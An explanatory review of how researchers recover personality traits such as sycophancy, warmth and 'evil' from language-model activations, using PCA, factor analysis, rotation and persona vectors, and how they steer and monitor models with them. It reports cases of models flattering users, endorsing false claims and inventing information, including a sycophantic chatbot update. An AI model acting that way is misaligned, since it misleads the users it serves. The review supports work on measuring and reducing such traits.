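# Implicit Personality Traits in Language Models and Their Identification Without Labels

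## Personality traits, directions in a model, and where labels come in

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers train it further to answer as a helpful assistant, and users often describe that assistant as they would a person, as warm, blunt, evasive or eager to please. Researchers look for patterns that correspond to these traits in the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes. If deceptiveness has a recognisable pattern, developers could measure it, track how it changes during training and perhaps reduce it.

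The usual way to find a signature starts with labelled examples, which a person or another program has marked as showing the trait. Labels exist only for traits that someone thought to look for, and developers sometimes overlook one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that was markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days of releasing it. A method that could list a model's traits without labels would not have depended on someone deciding to look for sycophancy.

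### What psychologists mean by a trait

A trait is a stable characteristic, such as bravery or stubbornness, that people infer from how someone speaks and acts. For example, people might call someone stubborn after watching them refuse three times.

The lexical hypothesis is that the differences between people that matter to a community end up in its language, and that the most important ones tend to get a single word each. In 1884, Francis Galton went through a dictionary and estimated that it held a thousand words for character. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted 17,953 English terms, about 4,500 of them for lasting traits. Later psychologists collected ratings of real people on much shorter lists of words. They used factor analysis, which infers a few hidden variables from many correlations, to find which words' ratings rose and fell together. The best-known result is the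 Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, people who call an acquaintance hard-working also tend to call her prepared and seldom call her messy, so factor analysis groups all three words under conscientiousness.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes that sycophancy is a combination of finer traits from HEXACO, a six-factor relative of the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. Sycophancy is neither one of the Big Five nor clearly part of any one of them. In one proposed mode, a gentle, flexible, dependent and imprudent character agrees to keep the peace. In another, a lively, flexible and insincere character agrees because it benefits from doing so. These are hypotheses, but if they are roughly right, two identical flattering replies could come from quite different mixtures of traits.

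Social psychologists have also studied the people doing the judging. In the 1940s Solomon Asch asked volunteers for their impression of someone intelligent, skilful, industrious, determined, practical and cautious. The list also included "warm" for some volunteers and "cold" for others. That one word changed the whole impression, while swapping "polite" for "blunt" did much less. The volunteers evidently had expectations about which other traits a warm person has. Psychologists call a set of such expectations an implicit personality theory. These theories vary slightly from person to person but share a broad structure. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) trace this structure to a 1968 study by Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues, who found two main axes in people's judgments, one social and one intellectual. Psychologists now call these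 axes warmth and competence.

These expectations can be wrong, even when readers are sure of them, for example that flatterers are also cowards. This matters more for language models than for people, because a model learns from text in which people describe one another, and it can learn what people commonly believe about flatterers without being a flatterer.

"Implicit" has two meanings in this research. In "implicit trait structure", it means that nobody stated the structure, though it can be recovered from ratings or from a model's internal numbers. One such unstated pattern is that sycophancy goes with insincerity and against bluntness. Elsewhere, "implicit" describes a disposition that a model shows but does not report. For example, a model might describe itself as frank on a questionnaire and then endorse a user's wrong sum. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Personality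 Illusion* that models' self-reported traits do not reliably predict their behaviour in tasks. Giving a model a persona shifted its questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. So even a method that recovers the unstated structure perfectly may not show how the model will act.

### Activations, directions and steering

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. Layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Geng and colleagues studied, each activation has 3,584 numbers and is therefore a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A trait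 direction is an arrow in that space.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, show how to get such an arrow. A user says he believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies that he is brilliant and that the answer is 5. If the same model answers 6 when the question is neutral, the reply earns two labels, one for sycophantic agreement and one for sycophantic praise. With enough labelled replies, the direction w for either behaviour is a subtraction:

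w = (average activation where the behaviour is present) − (average activation where it is absent)

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. If sycophantic replies average (3, 1) and the rest average (1, 1), the difference is w = (2, 0), so only the first entry tracks sycophancy. To score a new reply, we multiply its activation by w entry by entry and add up the results. A reply at (2.5, 4) scores 5 and a reply at (0.5, 4) scores 1. This score is called the projection. Dividing it by the length of w would give a distance, but the ranking would stay the same. Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method in the middle layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and separated sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly, with a result above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every positive example outranks every negative one.

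A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers steer the model by replacing each activation h with h + αw as it writes, where w is the direction and α sets the strength, and see whether its behaviour changes. In the Qwen model, steering showed that what people ordinarily call sycophancy includes at least two behaviours that can be controlled separately. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model endorse more false claims but barely affected its agreement with true ones or its rate of praise. Adding the praise direction changed its rate of praise and little else.

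The choice of layer matters too. In the early layers of the same model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to 0.07. Anyone who looked only at the early layers would have mislabeled a direction for agreement in general as sycophancy.

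*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), by contrast, reports that a direction found by the same kind of subtraction captured agreement in general. Steering with it also reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts, by 30% under neutral wording and 3% under casual wording. The two results are compatible because subtraction captures whatever differs between the two sets of text. If one set is both more flattering and more agreeable than the other, the direction reflects both traits.

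Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers that determine what it computes from any input. An adapter changes behaviour by adding weights. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common type of adapter, an engineer freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows have 65,536 in total. An adapter trained on flattering replies makes the model flatter, and removing it restores the original model. Researchers can therefore use adapters to plant a known trait and check whether a recovery method finds it.

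The remaining tool is the model judge, a second language model that scores or describes the first one's output. Researchers use it because reading tens of thousands of replies by hand is rarely practical. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each reply expressed a trait, and kept only replies that scored above 70 or below 30. On a sample of 100 replies, the judge agreed with human annotators 73% of the time, which is respectable for a coarse filter given that the annotators agreed with one another only 76% of the time.

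### Who has the trait

Suppose an activation projects strongly onto a sycophancy direction. It may be unclear who is being sycophantic.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) liken a language model to an author in *The Persona Selection Model*. In one example, a model that has had no assistant training continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. David writes her a lukewarm one. To produce that ending, the model has to represent David's ambition in some form, but that is no reason to think the model wants the job. On their account, later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users interact with that character. They leave open whether the model also has goals of its own that belong to no character. A trait can therefore belong to the model, to the character it plays, or to an author or person in a text it is processing.

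A model can use the same internal pattern for more than one character. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work on a pattern that was strongly active on texts in which humans behaved sycophantically. When researchers injected it into the model's activations, the Assistant became sycophantic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with dialogues that varied the two speakers' feelings independently. They found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for those of the other party. Neither set was specific to the Assistant, since dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions.

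Emotions are not traits, but if sycophancy works similarly, a high projection on a sycophancy direction while the model reads a courtier's speech reflects the courtier's sycophancy rather than the Assistant's. Steering is somewhat more informative because it shows that a direction can change how the Assistant behaves, but it doesn't show that the Assistant is disposed to behave that way without steering.

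### Five places where human knowledge enters

Researchers who don't label individual replies can still supply a good deal of knowledge about traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set out to map the characters that three open models can play, and derived the map's main axes from the data. Their method still used human knowledge, or another model's substitute for it, at five points.

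Labels first come in with the trait list. Lu and colleagues worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and later used the same procedure for 240 traits. If such a list omits sycophancy, the method produces no sycophancy direction. OpenAI's evaluations had roughly this gap. Even when the word is included, somebody must decide what it covers. The Cambridge Dictionary describes sycophants as praising the rich or powerful insincerely, usually for advantage, and it is hard to say what advantage a chatbot would gain. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) began with nine candidate facets, including hedging and excitement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a finding that experts mostly recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagree about many of the other candidates.

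The next step is choosing the prompts. For each role, the team used five instructions telling the model whom to play and 240 questions chosen to draw out differences between characters, which produced 1,200 replies per role. The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model shows much sycophancy. The model in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* agreed sycophantically 93% of the time under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one.

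Researchers then filter the replies. Lu and colleagues used a model to judge whether each reply was fully, somewhat or not at all in role, and discarded the failures. These judgments are labels, even if the method is described as label-free. Vennemeyer and colleagues also filtered the questions, keeping only those the model answered correctly under neutral wording, since a model that can't subtract 12 from 18 isn't being sycophantic when it agrees that the answer is 5. This rule is sensible, but it assumes that agreeing with a wrong answer is sycophantic only when the model can otherwise give the right one.

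Choosing the axes takes judgment too. Lu and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and needed 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, to cover 70% of the variation among roles. They focused on the first component, which ran from fantastical characters to Assistant-like ones. Because that component may not represent the same thing in another model, they used a different direction for most of their experiments. They calculated it by subtracting the average activation over roles from the default Assistant's average activation. A researcher studying sycophancy must similarly decide whether to use one axis or separate axes for agreement and praise.

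The last step is to name the components. The team did this by hand, looking at which roles lay at either end of each component, and put question marks after some of the names. One component in a Qwen model had caregiver, counselor and empath at one end and hacker, spy and saboteur at the other, and the team called it "empathetic" to "blunt", with a question mark. Someone worried about sycophancy might have called the caregiver end "eager to please", and the geometry alone could not show which name was right.

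When researchers describe a method as working "without labels", they usually mean that some, but seldom all, of these five inputs are absent. The structure Geng and colleagues recovered is unlabelled in the sense that they gave their method no information about which traits go together, but they supplied the trait scales, put the trait words in the prompts and filtered the replies with a judge. A method that starts from raw activations may need no trait words until the end, when a person looks at an unnamed direction and decides that it is sycophancy. The question is then which traits researchers can still recover, depending on which of the five inputs they remove.

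## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

Suppose a researcher removes as many of these inputs as possible and keeps only a table of numbers. Each row is a reply, and each column is a measurement, such as one entry of an activation or one rating. Nobody has marked which replies are warm or sycophantic. Many recovery methods reduce a table like this to a few axes. The table alone doesn't determine which axes matter, how they should be rotated, or which end of each is which, however many replies it contains.

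### Principal components and singular values

Principal component analysis (PCA) begins by subtracting each column's average. Suppose that after this step, four replies with two measurements each have the values (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first component is the arrow of length 1 along which the replies' projections vary most. In this example it is (0.71, 0.71), and the projections onto it have a variance of 4. The second component must be at right angles to the first, which leaves (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 1. The first component therefore accounts for 80% of the variation. With more columns, each new component is the arrow along which the projections vary most, among those at right angles to all the earlier components.

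Software usually finds all the components at once by singular value decomposition, which splits the centred table X into three parts:

X = UDVᵀ

The columns of V are the components. D holds the singular values, which measure the spread along each component, and UD holds every reply's projections. In the example the singular values are 4 and 2. Squaring them and dividing by the number of replies gives back the variances, 4 and 1. Singular value decomposition is thus one way to do PCA, provided the researcher has centred the columns of the data. Without centring, the leading axis may mostly point from zero towards the average reply.

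*Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) describes PCA as pure algebra. PCA makes no assumption about the process that produced the data, so it cannot support conclusions about that process.

### The common factor model

Factor analysis starts with a guess about where the numbers came from. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects were correlated, and proposed that one hidden ability lay behind them all. In the modern version, each measurement is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus some noise of its own. The weights are called loadings. If ratings of "warm" and "friendly" both have a loading of 0.8 on one factor, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each rating has a total variance of 1, so the factor explains 0.64 of it and the other 0.36 is private to that rating. For all the measurements together:

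R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

R is the table of correlations. Λ holds the loadings, with a row for each measurement and a column for each factor, and Ψ holds the private variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula assumes that the factors are uncorrelated with one another and with the noise.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the measurements, including their noise, whereas a factor is a hidden variable whose values researchers can only estimate. If one column is very noisy and unrelated to the rest, PCA may return a component that consists almost entirely of that column, while a factor model can put the noise into Ψ.

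Unlike PCA, the factor model can also be contradicted by data. If there is only one factor, any four measurements must satisfy r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃, where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first two. Spearman's grades roughly satisfied this equation, and he concluded that a single general intelligence existed. Larger sets of tests later did not satisfy it, and Louis Thurstone extended the model to several factors.

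Shalizi points out that Spearman's conclusion didn't follow even from his own data, because different processes can produce the same correlations. In 1914 Godfrey Thomson imagined that every test draws on a random selection from a huge pool of small, unrelated abilities. Shalizi simulated 50 people taking 11 tests that drew on 500 such abilities, and a one-factor model passed the usual test of fit (p = 0.24). A one-factor model can also reproduce the averages and correlations of data that come from two separate clusters. A "sycophancy factor" might therefore be one disposition, many small overlapping habits, or just a division between flattering replies and ordinary ones.

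### Variance is not importance

Suppose replies differ only in length, with a variance of 9, and warmth, with a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is then length, which accounts for 90% of the variance. A researcher who keeps only that component loses warmth entirely, even if users notice warmth most.

The usual remedy is to divide every column by its standard deviation. If length and warmth have one column each, both then have a variance of 1, and PCA cannot rank one above the other or distinguish them from any other pair of perpendicular axes. With activations, rescaling may not even equalize the two. Length could shift thousands of entries slightly while warmth shifts a few dozen, and length would still be the first component after rescaling.

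Researchers can instead compare replies of equal length, or subtract whatever length predicts. Both methods work well, but only if researchers have already decided that length is a nuisance, because in a study of long-windedness, length is the trait being studied.

### Rotated axes fit equally well

The table shows the loadings of four ratings on two factors. The two middle columns give one set, and the two right columns give the loadings after both axes turn by 45 degrees, which multiplies each 0.8 by 0.707.

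| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Overall goodness | Warmth over competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Friendly | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Competent | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Skilful | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

To get the correlation between two ratings, multiply their loadings factor by factor and add. For "warm" and "friendly", the original axes give 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 and the turned ones give 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. For "warm" and "competent", the original axes give 0 and the turned ones give 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The other pairs match too, and every private variance stays at 0.36. The same holds for any rotation matrix Q, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix:

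(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The correlations rule out a single factor, since one factor would make r₁₂ × r₃₄ equal to r₁₄ × r₂₃, and these products are 0.41 and 0. They determine the plane in which the two factors lie, but not the axes within it. A developer who assumes the first pair of axes would look for a way to make a model warmer without making it more competent, while one who assumes the second might look for a single control that raises both.

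PCA ranks axes by variance, so it cannot single out one pair of axes in this example, where the top two components tie at 1.64. Small differences in the data can then decide which pair of "traits" a researcher reports. Suppose raters have a slight halo effect, meaning that they mark someone they like a little higher on everything, and each warmth rating now correlates at 0.05 with each competence rating. PCA then returns overall goodness (1.74) followed by warmth minus competence (1.54). If there is no halo effect but "warm" and "friendly" correlate at 0.70 rather than 0.64, PCA returns warmth (1.70) followed by competence (1.64).

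### Signs and names

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because projections onto a direction and its opposite vary by the same amount. "Warm" can therefore be positive in one run and negative in another on the same data. Researchers fix the sign by convention and have to align signs before comparing runs.

Names also come from outside the calculation. Renaming the four ratings in the table A to D would not change any of the numbers. The entries of an activation vector have no names to begin with.

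### Assumptions that single out one set of axes

Thurstone addressed the rotation problem by preferring "simple structure", in which each measurement loads on as few factors as possible. Half of the loadings on warmth and competence are zero, while the turned axes have no zero loadings. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, automates this preference by turning the axes to maximise the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. For warmth, the squared loadings are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, with a variance of about 0.10. For overall goodness, all four are 0.32 and the variance is zero, so Varimax returns warmth and competence. The rotation doesn't change the fit, but according to *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024), experts more often recognise the variables it produces as important.

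Many statisticians dismissed rotation because an axis can be easy to interpret without being real. Rohe and Zeng (2020) defend it in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. They accept that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. But a theorem by James Clerk Maxwell shows that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent variables look the same from every angle. With any other distribution, the shape of the cloud of points contains information about the axes that the correlations leave out.

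Suppose each of two independent traits is absent from 90% of replies, which score 0 on it, and the rest score +1 or −1 equally often. If replies are plotted by their two scores, most lie at the centre and nearly all the others lie on the axes, forming a plus sign. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a Gaussian. In this example it is 10 along each trait's axis and 6.5 along axes turned by 45 degrees. A researcher can therefore find the original axes by searching for the highest kurtosis, without knowing what either trait is.

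Independent component analysis (ICA) works on this principle. It looks for axes along which the data are as independent, or as far from Gaussian, as possible. Rohe and Zeng prove that Varimax recovers the original factors, up to their order and signs, if the factors are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. Any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, so sufficiently sparse factors meet the second condition. In a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words in them, they found that the leading components formed streaks, and that Varimax aligned the streaks with the axes. Thurstone had recommended looking for such streaks decades earlier, and he warned that if the points fill a circle evenly, no placement of the axes is convincing.

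Real traits may be hard to separate this way. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size sufficient to recover the rotation, which grows steeply as the factors approach a Gaussian. Cutting the excess kurtosis from 1 to 0.1 can raise it about a hundredfold. A trait that every reply shows to some middling degree is therefore a poor candidate for separation. Independence is an even more awkward assumption, because implicit trait structure consists of correlated traits. If warm replies also tend to be generous, ICA may split what the two traits share into components that match neither "warm" nor "generous". Sparse autoencoders, covered below, also rely on sparsity, but they allow many more features than the activation has entries.

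### The impossibility result and its limits

ICA assumes that the hidden variables mix linearly, as weighted sums. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied what happens without that assumption. A representation is "disentangled" if changing one hidden variable, such as the colour of an object in a picture, changes only one of its numbers.

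Their theorem shows that, for two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations make every new variable depend on all the old ones without changing the joint distribution. One can build such a transformation by converting each variable to a Gaussian, rotating the result and reversing the conversion. A model built on the original variables and one built on the transformed variables then produce data with the same distribution. Any method that has only the data must return the same answer for both models, so its answer is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of variables.

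This is consistent with the results for ICA, because stretching and unstretching bends the space, which a linear model doesn't allow. Researchers who look for traits as linear directions in activations make a similar assumption, which may not hold for a given model. Even if it holds, they need sparsity, non-Gaussian data or something else to determine the rotation.

The theorem leaves open whether methods succeed in practice because real data happen to suit them. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks, each of which compressed pictures into ten numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. They tested six methods, each at six settings, on seven sets of pictures, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together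 explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest, so a network with a bad setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed.

Computing the scores required labels, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without them. The setting that scored best on one set of pictures by one measure matched or beat a randomly chosen setting in only 54.9% of trials when tested on a different set by a different measure. A longer version of the work, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the measures sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

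These experiments used pictures and one family of networks, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The theorem is more general, but it rules out recovery only when nothing is assumed about the method or the data. Locatello and colleagues suggest using information about which examples belong together, how data change over time, or what happens when a system intervenes. For instance, a researcher who knows that two replies answer the same question can subtract one from the other to remove much of the topic, without knowing which reply is warmer. Methods that look for deception through logical consistency similarly rely on the assumption that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

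### Checks on a recovered axis

Researchers first have to decide how many factors to keep. They commonly keep enough to explain a set share of the variance, but that share doesn't reliably show whether the factors are real. Shalizi cites simulations by Peterson (2000) in which data not generated by a factor model easily gave factors "explaining" 40 or 50% of the variance, while published factor analyses typically reported about 50%.

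Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the data with a scrambled copy. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, sets out the common version:

1. Compute the singular values of the table.
2. Shuffle the entries within each column separately, which keeps each column's values but breaks the links between columns.
3. Compute the singular values again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
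4. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds, say, 95% of the first singular values from the shuffled tables. Compare the second with the second, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

Dobriban proved that the procedure finds sufficiently large factors when the table has many columns and each factor affects more than a few of them. It can miss smaller factors. In the earlier example, the procedure would easily detect length, but length could also keep it from detecting warmth. Shuffling a column doesn't remove the variance that length added, so the shuffled tables overstate the noise and make the threshold too high for weaker factors. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, 2026) shows this in a simulation with 12 factors, where making one factor six times as strong raised the singular values of the shuffled data. Jha's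 remedy is to replace each entry with its rank within its column before shuffling.

The next check is whether the axes are stable. In a split-half test, a researcher divides the replies at random, analyses each half and compares the axes. Dividing by question is stricter, because otherwise the same topics turn up in both halves. If the method involves random training or sampling, the researcher also reruns it with new seeds. Two components with nearly equal variance can rotate into each other between runs, so it may be fairer to compare the planes they span.

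The usual measure of agreement between two sets of loadings, x and y, is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity of the two sets of loadings, and researchers ignore its sign if they have not aligned the axes. Many treat values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair agreement and values of 0.95 or more as showing the same factor. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes such cut-offs as mostly rules of thumb. They can also mislead when all the loadings have the same sign. For example, the loadings (0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8) have a congruence of 0.94, even though the measurements with the highest loadings in one set have the lowest in the other and the ordinary correlation between the sets is −1.

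A permutation test estimates how often a match as good as the observed one would arise by chance. Suppose a researcher recovers five components from 40 trait words and reports the one that best matches human ratings of warmth. The researcher then shuffles the human ratings among the words 999 times and finds the best match among the five components each time. If 12 shuffles do at least as well as the real ratings, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.013. Testing only the winning component against the shuffles would make the p-value too low, because the researcher had five chances to find a match. A low p-value would not show that the component represents warmth, since a component for general likeability could match the same ratings just as well.

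## Directions built from the name of a trait

A researcher who names a trait in advance avoids much of this ambiguity. If half the replies come from a model told to flatter and half from a model told to be candid, the researcher already knows which groups to compare and which end of the axis represents flattery. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises the best-known method of this kind, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, which turns a trait's name and a short description into a direction called a persona vector. A label-free method is worth using only if it does about as well or finds traits that nobody would have named.

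### From a name to a vector

The pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model reads the name and description of a trait and writes opposing instructions, for example to flatter the user or to be candid. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A model judge scores every answer for the trait, and the pipeline drops answers that didn't follow their instruction.
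4. For each remaining answer, the pipeline averages the activations over all the answer's tokens, one layer at a time.
5. It subtracts the average for the candid answers from the average for the flattering ones.

Later papers have used the recipe at different scales. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five versions of each instruction and 20 questions, and keeps answers that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses 240 questions and 2,400 answers for each of 240 traits.

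Suppose activations have two entries, and the filter keeps flattering answers that score at least 50 and candid ones that score below 50.

| Instruction | Activation | Judge's score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter | (4, 3) | 90 | Yes |
| Flatter | (3, 2) | 70 | Yes |
| Flatter | (1, 1) | 20 | No |
| Be candid | (1, 2) | 5 | Yes |
| Be candid | (0, 1) | 10 | Yes |
| Be candid | (5, 3) | 60 | No |

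The kept answers average (3.5, 2.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so the persona vector is (3, 1). Without the filter, the averages would be (2.67, 2) and (2, 2), and the vector would be (0.67, 0). Filtering makes the vector nearly five times as long and changes its direction. If the second entry tracks answer length, the filtered vector measures a mixture of flattery and length.

Projection and steering then work as before. For example, steering at a strength of 0.5 adds (1.5, 0.5) to the activation at each token. This moves an activation of (1, 1) to (2.5, 1.5) and raises its score from 4 to 9.

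### What the vectors predicted

Anthropic focused on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering the models with the evil vector made them talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information.

The team also tested whether the vectors could predict a trait before the model wrote anything. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Projections measured before the reply tended to be higher when the reply then showed the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) builds on this result with a tool that projects the last token of a system prompt onto each persona vector to show a chatbot's designer what to expect. Both tests used prompts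 written to call for more or less of a trait, so anyone who read the prompts could have made a similar prediction.

Predicting the effect of training data is a harder test, because the data need not mention the trait. One of Anthropic's datasets contained wrong answers to maths problems, and models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. To predict such shifts, the team compared the projections of the dataset's answers with those of the answers the model would have given by itself. In the two-entry example, a training answer at (3, 2) scores 11. If the model's own answer to the same question is at (1, 1), it scores 4, and the "projection difference" is 7. This measure predicted well which datasets would produce which traits.

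Projection difference also worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the conversations with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models trained on a random selection, and models trained on those with the lowest usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed every conversation that openly showed the trait. Among the remaining conversations, requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high on sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. The vector picked out examples that a judge had passed, which is the best evidence that a persona vector contains more than the judge's opinions.

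The team then tried two ways to counter the shifts. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the bad trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a common test of general ability. Adding the vector during training worked better. The vector was already pushing the model towards the trait, so fitting the data required less change to the weights. The trait stayed low after training, with little or no loss on MMLU.

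### What people still supply

No one labels replies by hand in this pipeline, but knowledge of traits still enters at all five of the points listed earlier. A person names and defines the trait before the work begins, and the axis takes that name. One language model uses the definition to write the prompts, and another uses it to filter the replies. The method produces one axis per trait by construction, but someone still chooses the layer. *Persona Matters* uses a layer halfway through each model, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies altruism, uses layer 20 of 28.

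Anthropic presents the little effort its pipeline takes as a strength, because in principle the pipeline can handle any trait "given only a definition of what the trait means." That description is fair when someone already has a worrying trait in mind. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their method could map the whole space of personas, and whether that space has natural axes.

The filter also requires the model to be able and willing to act out the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for vectors in partly trained models, and can find one only once the model writes coherent text that shows the trait strongly enough to pass the filter. Weaker forms of the trait may exist earlier. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, "evil" was the only one of the 240 traits for which fewer than five answers passed the filter on one side of the comparison. The pipeline then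 used the unfiltered answers, so the vector may largely reflect the difference between refusing a request and answering it.

A vector may also work well only for the persona it was extracted from. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* repeats the extraction while the model plays different personas, and finds that the directions for a single trait, such as assertiveness, differ from each other and in how well they steer the model and detect the trait. Developers would most want a monitor to work when a conversation has drawn the model into another role, but a monitor built on the ordinary Assistant could become less accurate in that situation.

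### Fifty-three traits in two models

One way to address the problem of naming traits is to include many of them. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) took 53 traits from psychology, education research and work on AI, and built a persona vector for each in the open models Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They added each vector at several layers and at strengths from 0 to 2.5, and used gpt-oss-20b to score the replies from 0 to 100.

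They sorted the traits using two numbers. The baseline, B, is the average score without steering. The gain, Δ, is the rise in score between steering strengths 0 and 2.5, averaged over the layers they tried.

- **Natural:** B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10, so the model already shows the trait.
- **Steerable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with the score tending to rise with strength in at least one layer.
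- **Intractable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the model won't produce usable examples.

| Domain | Example | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Empathy | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | Sycophantic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching | Patient | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
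| Agentic | Resourceful | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

All nine traits of a good autonomous worker were natural in both models, as were most traits of a kind teacher. The largest gains were in traits that developers try to train out or at least don't aim for. Hyperbole gained most in both models, by 42 and 46 points, and sycophancy gained 33 in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's defaults follow the norms of its training, and that steering mostly brings out departures from those norms.

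Some of this pattern follows from the definitions. A trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it counts as natural whatever its vector does. Subtracting the vectors would have shown whether natural traits can be turned down, but the team didn't do this systematically. Gains are also averaged over layers, so a vector that adds 40 points at one layer and nothing at four others has a gain of 8. If the baseline is low, the trait is classed as intractable even though it is easy to steer at that one layer.

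Zeng and colleagues also tried a shortcut that skips steering. They classified a trait as natural if the baseline was at least 70, intractable if the model refused to produce examples, and steerable otherwise. The shortcut agreed with the full procedure on 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. They recommend it because the full procedure takes about 13 hours of GPU time per trait. But the shortcut doesn't use activations, so most of the classifications could have come from rating ordinary replies.

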